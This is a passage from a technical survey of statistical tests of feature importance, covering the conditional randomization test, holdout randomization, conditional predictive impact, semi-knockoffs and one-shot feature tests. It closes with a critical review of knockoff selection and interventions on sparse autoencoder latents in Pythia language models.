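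Knockoffs can help with that part of an audit if the protected attribute is used as the outcome. The filter then tests which features carry information about the attribute beyond what the other features carry. Raskutti and colleagues formalise the search for proxies this way. But redundant features are a problem here, as they usually are for knockoffs. If postcode and school district predict group membership about equally well, neither adds much to the other and the filter may select neither, even though a model can recover membership from either one.

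## Tests applied to a model that is already trained

An auditor or scientist often has a finished model and does not want to train another on augmented data. Several tests can use the existing model by replacing a feature's values with artificial ones and measuring how much the model's loss or output changes. Most of them test which features matter in the data and use the model only to supply a score, but two test which features mattered for a single prediction.

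### The conditional randomization test

These tests build on the conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues described as an alternative to knockoffs. It retrains the model many times, but the later tests keep its logic and drop the retraining. To test feature $X_j$, the analyst needs the distribution of $X_j$ given the other features and follows three steps:

1. Train the learner on the real data and compute a score $T_j$, such as the absolute value of a lasso coefficient.
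2. Draw a new column for feature $j$ from its distribution given the other columns, without looking at the outcome. Put it in place of the real column, retrain and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times to get $T_j^{(1)}, \dots, T_j^{(K)}$.
3. Compute the p-value

$$P_j = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T_j^{(k)} \ge T_j\}}{K+1}.$$

If $X_j$ is null, the outcome carries no information about it beyond what the other features carry, so the real column is one more draw from the same distribution as the artificial columns. The $K+1$ scores are then equally likely to come in any order. With $K = 19$, the real score beats all 19 artificial ones with probability at most 1/20, and the p-value is 0.05 when it does. The 1s added in the p-value formula count the real column among the draws, so the p-value can never be zero.

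Suppose there are 600 features, the target FDR is 10% and the analyst hopes for 20 discoveries. Benjamini–Hochberg then requires the p-values of those 20 features to be at most $0.1 \times 20/600 = 0.0033$. This takes at least 299 draws per feature, or 179,400 training runs in total, while the knockoff filter needs one training run.

Candès and colleagues compared the conditional randomization test with knockoffs on simulated data with 400 rows, 600 features (40 of them relevant), and a yes-or-no outcome. The test had somewhat higher power and a similar FDR. Even with shortcuts, it took nearly all of the comparison's roughly three years of serial computing time, while knockoffs took about six hours. Its FDR guarantee is also weaker, because Benjamini–Hochberg does not strictly control the FDR when p-values depend on one another in arbitrary ways.

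### One model and held-out rows

*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) removes the retraining by changing the score. The analyst splits the rows, trains one model on the first part, and uses its average loss on the second part as the score. For each draw, the program replaces feature $j$ in the held-out rows and recomputes the loss. The p-value has the same form as before, but counts the draws whose loss is no higher than that on the real data. In the example above, this replaces 179,400 training runs with one training run and 179,400 rounds of prediction.

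The rows must be held out because artificial values tend to raise the loss on a model's own training rows, even for a null feature.

The p-value is valid for any model that does not depend on the held-out rows, and a poor model only reduces power. In the simulations by Tansey and colleagues, power rose with the model's predictive accuracy, except for random forests, which had low power throughout. Tansey and colleagues suggest that most artificial values are close to the real ones, so few cross a tree's split and many predictions do not change. Ties count as evidence against the feature when the p-value is calculated.

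Analysts usually hold out only 10% to 20% of the rows, which leaves little data for testing. A cross-validated version trains five models and tests each on the rows left out of its training. It had more power, and its p-values were valid or conservative in simulations, but Tansey and colleagues did not prove that they always are.

The test also depends on the estimated distribution of each feature given the others. Tansey and colleagues simulated data with 500 rows and 500 features, 40 of them relevant, and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features. When they estimated the distributions once with neural networks, the FDR exceeded the 10% target. They then fitted 100 networks to resampled data and used the spread among them to weight each comparison conservatively, which brought the FDR close to the target with little loss of power.

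With a lasso as the model, the cross-validated test found about 45% of the relevant features, and lasso knockoffs found about 15%. The gap would probably be smaller on other data, because this design is unusually bad for knockoffs. When every pair of features has a correlation of exactly 0.5, the usual way of generating Gaussian knockoffs makes every column an exact combination of three others, so the lasso can easily spread a relevant feature's weight across other columns.

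### Conditional predictive impact

Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, use a single artificial version of the feature and get the uncertainty from the variation between rows. The program trains a model $f$ on the original features and makes a knockoff copy of feature $j$. For each row $i$ that the model has not seen, it computes the loss with the copy in place of the original and subtracts the loss on the real row:

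$$\Delta_i = L(f, \tilde z_i) - L(f, z_i).$$

The *conditional predictive impact* (CPI) is the expected value of $\Delta_i$, estimated by the average over the rows. The null hypothesis is that the real values do not help, meaning that the model's expected loss is at least as high on the real data as with the copy.

In large samples, a one-sided t-test divides the average by its standard error. In small samples, Watson and Wright use a version of Fisher's exact test that reverses the signs of the $\Delta_i$ in all $2^n$ possible ways, or in a random sample of them. The p-value is the share of sign patterns with an average at least as large as the observed one. If the loss rises for all five patients in a test set, only the observed pattern out of 32 has an average that large, so the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. With an exact knockoff copy of a null feature, each $\Delta_i$ is as likely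 to be positive as negative, so this test is exact.

The null hypothesis is weaker than conditional independence. It can be true for a relevant feature if the loss is squared error and the feature affects only the spread of the outcome, or if the model ignores the feature, whatever the loss. Rejecting it is therefore evidence that the feature is relevant, but failing to reject it is not evidence that the feature is irrelevant. Watson and Wright argue that an analyst who cares only about squared error doesn't need features that leave it unchanged, and that a likelihood-based loss can detect features that affect only the spread.

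The test was applied to linear regression, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine on 10,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 rows and correlated features. The false positive rate stayed at or below the 5% level for all four. Power reached 100% for strong effects, except when linear regression was used to test nonlinear ones.

They also compared CPI with three other tests. Leave-one-covariate-out, which retrains the model without the feature, had less power and too many false positives with a neural network on nonlinear data. A test that splits up the explained variance rejected true null hypotheses in up to 100% of cases with random forests. The generalised covariance measure of Shah and Peters was the strongest on linear data but had almost no power on nonlinear data.

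Watson and Wright compared CPI with the knockoff filter, using a lasso on 300 rows and 1,000 features, of which 60 were relevant. CPI with Benjamini–Hochberg had more power when the features were independent and less when the correlation between neighbouring features exceeded 0.5. Unlike the filter, CPI has no minimum number of selected features, and it gives each feature a p-value and a confidence interval.

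CPI can also test a set of features together. Watson and Wright trained a random forest on 13,064 genes from 94 breast tumours to recognise an aggressive subtype, then tested 2,609 known gene sets. Making the knockoff copies took about 49 hours. At a 5% FDR, they selected 660 sets, including 24 of the 73 from breast cancer research. They therefore selected 33% of the breast cancer sets and 25% of all sets, which is only modest evidence that the test finds relevant sets. With so few tumours, the estimated correlations between genes are also too rough to guarantee good copies.

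In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial object to t-tests on such loss differences. With more training data, a model usually depends less on a null feature, so the differences shrink towards zero and the normal approximation behind the test can fail. Shrinkage alone does little harm, because the test divides by the standard error. The approximation is worst when a model ignores the feature in nearly every row, as a forest may, because only a few rows then have nonzero differences. The sign-reversal test avoids this problem.

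They also point out that the CPI differences cannot serve as $W$ statistics in the knockoff filter. Swapping feature $j$ with its copy changes the model inputs used to compute the other features' differences, so it can change their statistics and violate the flip-sign property.

### Testing without held-out rows

*Semi-knockoffs* also describes a test that can use the training rows. The test compares two artificial versions of feature $j$, not the real values. One regression predicts $X_j$ from the other features, and a second predicts it from the other features and the outcome. The test adds a randomly chosen residual to each prediction, substitutes each result for $X_j$ in the model, and compares the two losses.

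If $X_j$ is null, the outcome does not improve the prediction of $X_j$, so the two artificial versions of it have the same distribution and the loss difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. If $X_j$ is relevant, the version that uses the outcome is closer to the real column and should have a lower loss. The model may have memorised patterns in the real column, but this affects both versions alike. A Wilcoxon test on the paired losses gives a p-value for each feature. Because the program draws the versions separately for every feature, the signs of the loss differences are independent enough for the knockoff+ threshold.

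The finite-sample guarantees assume that the analyst knows both regression functions. For estimated functions, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the two loss distributions converge as the number of rows grows. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the signs behave as required. Their regressions are simple and regularised, so that adding a useless outcome column changes them little.

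In simulations with 300 rows and 50 features, the method had clearly more power than the holdout randomization test. Averaging over five random draws increased the power further. A boosted-tree model also explained more of the variance when trained on all the rows, 91% instead of 88.6%.

### Why shuffling a column gives a different answer

Permutation importance is simpler than any of these tests because shuffling a column needs no model of the feature distribution, but shuffling breaks the column's links with the other features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions shuffled data in which children are retired and people finished high school before they were born. The model then has to *extrapolate*, or predict for inputs unlike any in its training data, and its training did not determine what it should predict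 there.

Drawing an artificial value from a feature's distribution given the other features avoids this, since the new row has the same distribution as a real one. Replacing a single feature with its exact knockoff copy also preserves the row's distribution.

The difference is large when features are strongly correlated. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.99, the fitted model $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ has a mean squared error of 1.005 when the noise has variance 1. Shuffling the null feature $X_2$ raises the error to 1.5, while redrawing $X_2$ given $X_1$ leaves it at 1.005.

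*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, gives a formula for least-squares regression. Averaged over shuffles, the total squared error on the training rows rises by

$$2\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient. The score depends on the coefficient and the spread of the feature, and the correlation with other features affects it only through the coefficient.

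Shuffling also invalidates hypothesis tests. When Tansey and colleagues used shuffled columns in place of conditional draws in their simulation, the FDR rose to nearly 80% against a target of 10%.

Borgonovo and colleagues measured how correlation between features affects importance scores, using a test function from Hooker, Mentch and Zhou that is a weighted sum of ten features. Raising the correlation between the first two features from 0 to 0.9 lowers their true conditional importance from 0.167 to 0.033, because each then adds little information beyond the other. The scores that shuffling gave these two features stayed near their uncorrelated value for linear regression and a neural network, and rose for a random forest.

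Their remedy uses quantile matching to convert each feature to a normal distribution, draws new values on that scale and converts them back. One version predicts the converted feature from the others and shuffles only the residuals. The other makes Gaussian knockoff copies. The quantile step keeps every new value within the observed range. Both versions are exact if the converted features are jointly Gaussian. On the test function, both gave scores close to the true values for linear regression and the neural network, and more variable scores for the forest.

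The effect was much larger on the Boston housing data, which cover 506 areas. The model was a linear regression with pairwise interactions. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of house prices is only 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled rows than a constant guess. The score for ZN fell to 0.72 with shuffled residuals, but only to 54 with knockoff copies. The two versions should estimate the same quantity, so at least one of them did not reproduce the dependence between these features.

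SHAP values had the same defect on this model. For a house worth 8.8, where the average is 22.5, the property tax rate got a SHAP value of 448, and one of the predictions used to compute it was about −1,000. Extrapolation had little effect on the random forest, because its predictions are averages of outcomes in the training data and so cannot fall outside the range of those outcomes.

According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), conditional draws can badly understate the importance of highly correlated features, because they estimate the same quantity as dropping the feature and retraining. In the two-feature example, the model $f = X_1$ relies on $X_1$ alone. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the error from 1 to 3, but redrawing it given $X_2$ raises the error only to 1.04. Conditional draws are therefore suited to measuring what $X_1$ adds to $X_2$, but they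 give little information about how heavily the model relies on $X_1$.

The R package xplainfi supports both kinds of score. Burk and colleagues advise averaging the score over repeated random draws, because a single draw makes it noisy.

### Testing a single prediction

The tests so far concern a whole population. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey test which parts of one input mattered for the model's output. They define a feature as important if the output is surprising compared with the outputs for *counterfactual* inputs, in which an uninformative value replaces the feature. Testing the output for conditional independence would not help, since a dense network's output depends on every feature.

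Let $x$ be the input, $x_S$ the values of a set of features $S$, such as a patch of pixels, and $x_{-S}$ the rest of the input. The analyst chooses a distribution $Q$ for replacement values of $x_S$ given $x_{-S}$, and a statistic $T$ of the model's output $f(x)$, such as the score for the predicted class. The null hypothesis is that $T(f(x))$ tends to be no larger than $T(f(\tilde x))$, where $\tilde x$ is $x$ with $x_S$ replaced by a draw from $Q$.

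The choice of $Q$ determines what the test means. If $Q$ were the true distribution of $x_S$ given the rest, the real value would be a typical draw from it, and the null hypothesis would hold for every feature. $Q$ therefore has to describe inputs without the content of interest, for instance with background in place of the animal, and these inputs must be realistic so that the model does not extrapolate.

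The *Interpretability Randomization Test* (IRT) follows the conditional randomization test. For each set $S$, it draws $K$ replacements, runs the model on each, and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T(f(\tilde x^{(k)})) \ge T(f(x))\}}{K+1}.$$

The method then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values of all the sets. This takes thousands of draws per feature when there are many features, which is too slow if a large network generates the replacements.

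The *One-Shot Feature Test* (OSFT) draws one replacement per set and computes the difference $z = T(f(x)) - T(f(\tilde x))$. It treats these differences as $W$ statistics and selects the sets whose difference reaches the knockoff+ threshold. To detect changes in either direction, the test draws a second replacement and defines $T$ as the squared distance from the model's output on that replacement.

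Burns and colleagues prove that the OSFT controls the FDR at the target level $\alpha$ if the differences are independent. Independence usually fails when the tests cover several parts of one input, because each difference depends on the same surrounding features. They also prove a looser bound of $N\alpha$ for several independent inputs with at most $N$ tested sets each.

The looser bound is uninformative in the paper's applications. The paper tests 222 hand-drawn patches in 50 images at a target of 20%, so at least one image has five or more patches, and the bound is at least 100%. The evidence for FDR control therefore comes from simulations.

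In the simulations, each feature had a 30% chance of coming from an "interesting" distribution centred on 4, and $Q$ was the ordinary distribution. One model had 100 features in pairs and added a weight to its output whenever both features in a pair had an absolute value of at least 3. The other was a neural network that had learned to add up the absolute values of 25 features. The table gives the power of the one-sided tests at a 20% FDR target, with the measured FDR in parentheses.

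| Features | Model | IRT | OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Threshold | 39% (0.2%) | 84% (0.6%) |
| Independent | Neural network | 98% (13.9%) | 96% (21.2%) |
| Correlated | Threshold | 0% (0%) | 2.5% (7.3%) |
| Correlated | Neural network | 72% (12.9%) | 61% (14.2%) |

The IRT probably had lower power on the threshold model with independent features because it used only $K = 100$ draws. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/101, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 20% can select features with that value only if they make up at least about 5% of all the features tested, which is not much less than the share that were important.

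Burns and colleagues also compared both tests with LIME, SHAP, three gradient-based scores and L2X, which trains a network to pick informative features. None of these methods has a cutoff with a known error rate, so the comparison used the true answers to choose the best cutoff for each at a given FDR. The two tests still had higher power than the other methods in most settings and about the same power as the best of them in the rest. But the simulation defined the true answers by the tests' own null hypothesis. A feature with an ordinary value counted as unimportant even though the neural network added it to the output, so the comparison penalized SHAP for crediting a feature that the model did use.

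The image examples use Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and a second network that fills in a removed patch with plausible background. In one photograph of two impala, the classifier gave the class "impala" a probability of 0.904. LIME selected the animal on the left, while the OSFT selected only the one on the right. Replacing the left animal with background lowered the probability to 0.898, and replacing the right one lowered it to 0.307. Both selections look reasonable to a viewer, so judging the explanations by eye would not have exposed LIME's error.

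The OSFT selected 72 of the 222 hand-drawn patches. But a poor replacement can cause a false selection. In a photograph of an airship, the test selected a patch of empty sky because the filled-in version looked unnatural and lowered the probability from 0.970 to 0.811. The selections also depend on the exact positions of the patches. In a separate run with 169 automatically chosen patches, the selections before and after moving each patch by one pixel horizontally and vertically overlapped by 75% on average (patches selected both times divided by patches selected at least once).

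The text experiment tested 95,518 words in 1,000 film reviews with a sentiment classifier, using replacement words proposed by the language model BERT. About 4% of the words were selected at a 15% target, among them "terrible", "disappointed" and "wonderful". A language model that predicted words perfectly would make the null hypothesis true for every word, so these selections depend partly on how BERT's suggestions differ from what reviewers write.

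### The tests side by side

The table includes the knockoff filter for comparison. "Exact draws" means that the analyst knows the distribution from which the artificial values must come.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Training needed | Output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff filter | Outcome independent of the feature given the others | One new model on augmented data | List of features | FDR at most $q$ with exact copies |
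| Conditional randomization test | Same | A new model for every feature and draw | p-value per feature | Valid p-values with exact draws |
| Holdout randomization test | Same | None beyond the model under test | p-value per feature | Valid p-values with exact draws and held-out rows; none proved for cross-validation |
| Conditional predictive impact | Real values do not lower the model's expected loss | None beyond the model under test | Effect size, p-value and confidence interval | Approximate for the t-test; exact for sign reversal with exact copies and held-out rows |
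| Semi-knockoffs | Outcome independent of the feature given the others | Two small regressions per feature | p-values or a list | Exact if both regression functions are known |
| Interpretability Randomization Test | Output for this input no larger than with uninformative replacements | None for the model; a generator of replacements | Important parts of one input | FDR at most $\alpha$ if the p-values are independent or positively dependent |
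| One-Shot Feature Test | Same as for the Interpretability Randomization Test | None for the model; a generator of replacements | Important parts of one or more inputs | FDR at most $\alpha$ if the differences are independent; $N\alpha$ for independent inputs with up to $N$ parts each |

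## Testing concepts and internal features of neural networks

So far, the filter has tested the columns of a data table. This is awkward for images and text because a single pixel or word position has no fixed meaning. The same pixel can show an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next. A trained network computes quantities whose meaning is more consistent across inputs, and the filter can test those instead. The analyst freezes the network, passes every input through it and records $p$ internal quantities for each. The filter then runs as before on the table of these quantities.

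The inputs in this table should be ones whose outcomes were not used to train the network. Otherwise the internal quantities already reflect some of the noise in those outcomes while their knockoff copies do not, which causes the same bias as screening on the same outcomes. The quantities should also come from a single layer. Each unit in a later layer is an exact function of the units in an earlier one, so if the table held both complete layers, all the later units would be null.

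An early use of knockoffs inside a network had a different aim, to make image classifiers smaller. In *SCOP*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2020) set out to remove redundant filters, the units of a convolutional network that each scan the image for one pattern. They passed the input images and their knockoff copies through the trained network, so each filter produced one response to the real image and one to the copy. Training then gave each filter's two responses weights that add up to 1, and they removed the filters with the lowest weight on the real response.

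Passing knockoff copies of the inputs through a network does not automatically produce valid knockoffs of its internal responses. A unit in a linear layer mixes many inputs, so swapping its output with the copy's output does not correspond to swapping any set of inputs. Tang and colleagues proved only that the means and covariances still match when suitable random noise is added at each layer. They also removed a fixed share of the filters instead of using a knockoff threshold, so the result has no error-rate guarantee. Their method compressed networks well, removing 57.8% of a standard image classifier's parameters while reducing its accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Liao and colleagues similarly deleted a preset share of a network's weights after selecting its inputs, and their error control does not extend to the weights.

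### Concepts in image classifiers

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) do use the threshold in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*. They want to explain image classes by *concepts*, such as the width of a pen stroke or whether a face has a beard. Without concept annotations, they train a variational autoencoder on the images and treat each of its hidden variables as a concept. With annotations, they train a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts the annotated concepts and then predicts the class from those predictions alone.

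The concept network is trained on one part of the images, and concepts are selected using the rest. The outcome is the image's true class, not a model's prediction. The autoencoder's training pushes its hidden variables towards a Gaussian distribution, so second-order knockoffs are a reasonable choice for them. For the bottleneck model, the concepts are mapped into the range from −1 to 1 and Deep Knockoffs is trained on them. A lasso on the concepts and their knockoffs gives the scores, and knockoff+ sets the cutoff.

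Their FDR theorem defines an unimportant concept as one with a coefficient of zero in the best linear prediction of the class. This differs from conditional independence, and the coin-flip argument does not cover it. Suppose one image in ten shows a seven, and the sevens are the images with the most extreme values, high or low, of some normally distributed concept. By symmetry, the best linear coefficient is zero, so the concept counts as unimportant. But the sevens' extreme values make the estimated coefficient vary a lot. In large samples, it is larger in absolute value than the coefficient of an independent copy about 70% of the time, while the filter assumes 50%. With exact copies, the method still controls the FDR in the usual sense, under which this concept is relevant.

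To check the FDR, Xu and colleagues took concepts from 202,599 celebrity photographs and generated artificial classes from a few randomly chosen concepts. Over 10 trials with a 10% target, the FDR stayed within the target for both kinds of concept, but usually exceeded it when they instead kept every concept with a nonzero lasso coefficient. The artificial classes followed a linear rule, so this test could not reveal the problem with the sevens.

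On real classes, the filter selected more than 80% of the concepts. Xu and colleagues explain that this happens because all the learned concepts depend on the class to some degree, and they found the resulting lists too long to be useful. To shorten the lists, they keep the same filter but train a linear classifier on the concepts while training the concept network. They penalise the absolute size of the classifier's weights, which concentrates the information about the class in fewer concepts.

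Xu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits printed in six colours, with the digit as the class. Without the penalty, the filter selected concepts for colour and brightness as well as for shape and stroke width. With the penalty, it dropped colour and brightness. They call the colour and brightness selections false positives, but they judged this by looking at the images that the concepts produce. A hidden variable that mainly controls colour can also carry a little information about shape, in which case selecting it is correct under the filter's definition. Their own explanation of the 80% figure implies that this often happens. There is a similar doubt about their results on the photographs, where the class was gender. They describe "blond hair" as subjectively unimportant, but hair colour may well help to predict gender among celebrities.

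They also set each hidden variable to values between −3 and 3, generated the resulting images and recorded how often a separate digit classifier changed its answer. The filter tended to select the variables that changed the answer most. Changing a concept and observing the effect gives better evidence that it matters to a classifier than selection alone.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

A *sparse autoencoder* learns to rebuild the activations of one network layer from a much longer list of numbers, called *latents*. A penalty keeps most latents at zero for any one input. Researchers use latents because each one often responds to a single recognisable concept, whereas a neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

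An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, and many will correlate with any given label by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) therefore applied the knockoff filter to latents from the fourth of six layers in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoder had 32,768 latents, and the inputs were 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative.

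Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, made Gaussian knockoff copies with the equicorrelated construction and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 columns. $W$ was the difference between the absolute coefficients of a latent and its copy. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, knockoff+ set the threshold at 0.158 and selected 129 latents. The latent with the largest $W$ (1.553) was active in 74% of the sentences, while the third (1.289) was active in only 5%.

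The screening was sound because it used only activations, not the sentiment labels, and so did not favour the originals over their knockoffs. The knockoff+ threshold also fits the reported numbers. For 129 selections at a target false discovery rate of 10%, at most 11 latents can have a $W$ of −0.158 or lower.

The copies are the weakest part of the construction. Latents are never negative and are usually zero, whereas a Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. The third-ranked latent has an average activation of 0.161 and is active in 5.2% of sentences. A Gaussian column with the same mean and variance would be negative in at least 40% of them, so it is easy to tell from the original. The bound from *Robust inference with knockoffs* gives no protection, because a negative value is impossible under the true distribution and makes the observed divergence infinite. Enkhbayar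 mentions a "Gaussian surrogate" in the abstract, but claims control without any assumption of normality in the list of contributions.

A poor fit does not always inflate the FDR, though. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) reports that Gaussian copies of binary HIV mutation data kept the FDR near a 20% target in almost all cases. In simulations of sparse gut bacteria counts in *Nonparametric Bayesian Knockoff Generators for Feature Selection Under Complex Data Structure* (2021), Gaussian copies controlled the FDR best of the versions tested but had less power than copies from a more flexible model. However, Liao and colleagues found FDRs far above the target on skewed features with neural network scores.

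The lasso-type score probably helps here, since a linear score responds mostly to correlations, which Gaussian copies do reproduce. The error rate for the 129 latents may therefore be near 10%, but nobody has measured it. For this reason, *BRIDGE-KO*, which also used Gaussian copies, on sparse bacterial data, describes its selections as candidate signals and does not call them formally FDR-controlled.

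Enkhbayar could have measured the error rate by keeping the 512 real latents and simulating the labels, as Xu and colleagues did, but the study doesn't include this test. It also reports only one random draw of the copies, so we don't know how many of the 129 would be selected again with a second draw.

### What the 129 latents support

Enkhbayar suggests researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The FDR is an average over data sets and copies, so even with perfect copies this list could contain 20 or 30 null latents.

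The study also treats the 383 unselected latents as noise or spurious correlations, and concludes that about 75% of the most active latents carry no information about sentiment. But the filter limits only false selections, so an informative latent can still miss the threshold because its signal is weak or its knockoff copy is too similar to it. The equicorrelated construction makes such similarity likely with 512 correlated columns.

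The reported counts suggest that the selection missed some relevant latents. Of the 512 values of $W$, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If the copies are valid, null latents are as often negative as positive, so there should be no more than about 360 of them, which leaves at least 150 or so relevant latents. The 129 selected latents probably include fewer than 120 relevant ones. This estimate is rough, with an error of perhaps 20 either way, but it does not suggest that the unselected latents are all noise.

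A latent can also be null because other latents repeat its information. Autoencoders often split one concept across several latents, and if two of them respond to nearly the same words of praise, neither adds much once the other is known. The result also depends on the other 511 latents in the test. A latent may be selected only because it correlates with one of the 32,256 latents that the screening removed.

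Enkhbayar also interprets the five lowest values of $W$, from −0.445 to −0.297, as marking misleading latents that capture spurious relationships. But about half of all null latents should have a negative $W$, so each of these is most likely an ordinary null latent whose copy happened to do better in one draw. A new draw of copies could easily make its $W$ positive.

The average $W$ of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average absolute $W$ of the others, which Enkhbayar compares with a usual standard of 2 to 3. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selected latents are those with the highest $W$, which guarantees some gap. Selecting the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

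The other figure is a classification accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the same sentences that trained the classifier. The study describes the classifier once as using only the selected latents and once as using all 1,024 columns. Ordinary least squares with 1,024 columns of noise and 4,096 random labels classifies about 72% of its own training rows correctly, because it has so many coefficients to fit. With 129 columns of noise, the figure is about 57%. A penalty lowers both figures somewhat. So 77.4% is good evidence of signal if the classifier used only the selected latents, but weak evidence if it used all 1,024 columns. Accuracy on new sentences would have shown whether the classifier had found signal.

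Even a perfect version of this analysis would not show that Pythia uses the latents. The null hypothesis says that a latent carries no information about the sentiment label given the other 511. The labels came from human readers, and the network was trained to predict the next word and never saw them. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that the latent contains information about sentiment, but later layers may ignore it. Enkhbayar concedes in the limitations that association does not imply causal importance, but elsewhere calls the selected latents genuine computational features.

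### Interventions on a latent

Researchers test whether a network uses a latent by changing the latent and observing the output. *Ablation* removes the latent's contribution from the layer's activations and runs the remaining layers as usual. *Steering* adds a multiple of the latent's direction to those activations.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether models use the latents most strongly associated with particular words. It trained sparse autoencoders on two somewhat larger Pythia models and paired each latent with the next word that was most over-represented when the latent was active. It then ablated the 150 most strongly associated latents in each of four layers, on text that was not used to train the autoencoders or choose the words. A latent passed if removing it made the model clearly worse at predicting its word, and more so than at predicting other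 words. Among the 405 latents with matched controls, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were about equally active. The share that passed ranged from 24% to 58% across layers. Association is therefore a useful guide to which latents matter, but more than half of these latents failed, some perhaps because the test was too insensitive to detect a real effect.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why no statistic computed from activations and outcomes can show by itself whether a network uses an internal feature. Suppose two internal quantities are always equal on natural text and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first gives a slope of 1, but steering the first does not change the output. Because the two quantities never differ in the data, the data are equally consistent with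 a network that uses the first, the second or both. The argument applies to correlations, regression coefficients and knockoff statistics, even when the outcome is the network's own output.

When a network's weights are available, one backward pass per prompt is enough to get the missing information. It gives the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, which predicts the effect of a small change. Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Among ablations of single latents that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, and a regression on the latent's activation did so in 17% to 35%. The regression scored below 50% partly because it used the latent's activation only on the last word of the prompt. If a latent was active only on earlier words, the regression predicted no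 change, which counted as an error. The gradient's predictions were badly off for most latents when Guo and colleagues steered by five times a latent's highest observed activation.

A convincing study of the 129 sentiment latents would start with better knockoff copies that reproduce the exact zeros, for instance by modelling separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Training a generator for these copies takes many rows but no labels, so researchers can produce more data by running unlabelled film reviews through Pythia. The study would then intervene on the selected latents in new sentences. Pythia is not a sentiment classifier, so this test needs an output that depends on sentiment, such as how much more probable "great" is than "terrible" after a review followed by "Overall, the film was".

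Each latent also needs control latents that are about as active. Without them, a drop in performance could mean only that the ablation disturbed the layer. Enkhbayar correctly objects that interventions on hundreds of latents raise the same multiple testing problem as correlations do, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can handle the resulting p-values. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics study, has sensible terms for these stages of testing. An associated latent is a "candidate", becomes "validated" after passing on separate data and against matched controls, and counts as "causal" only once interventions change the model's output as expected.
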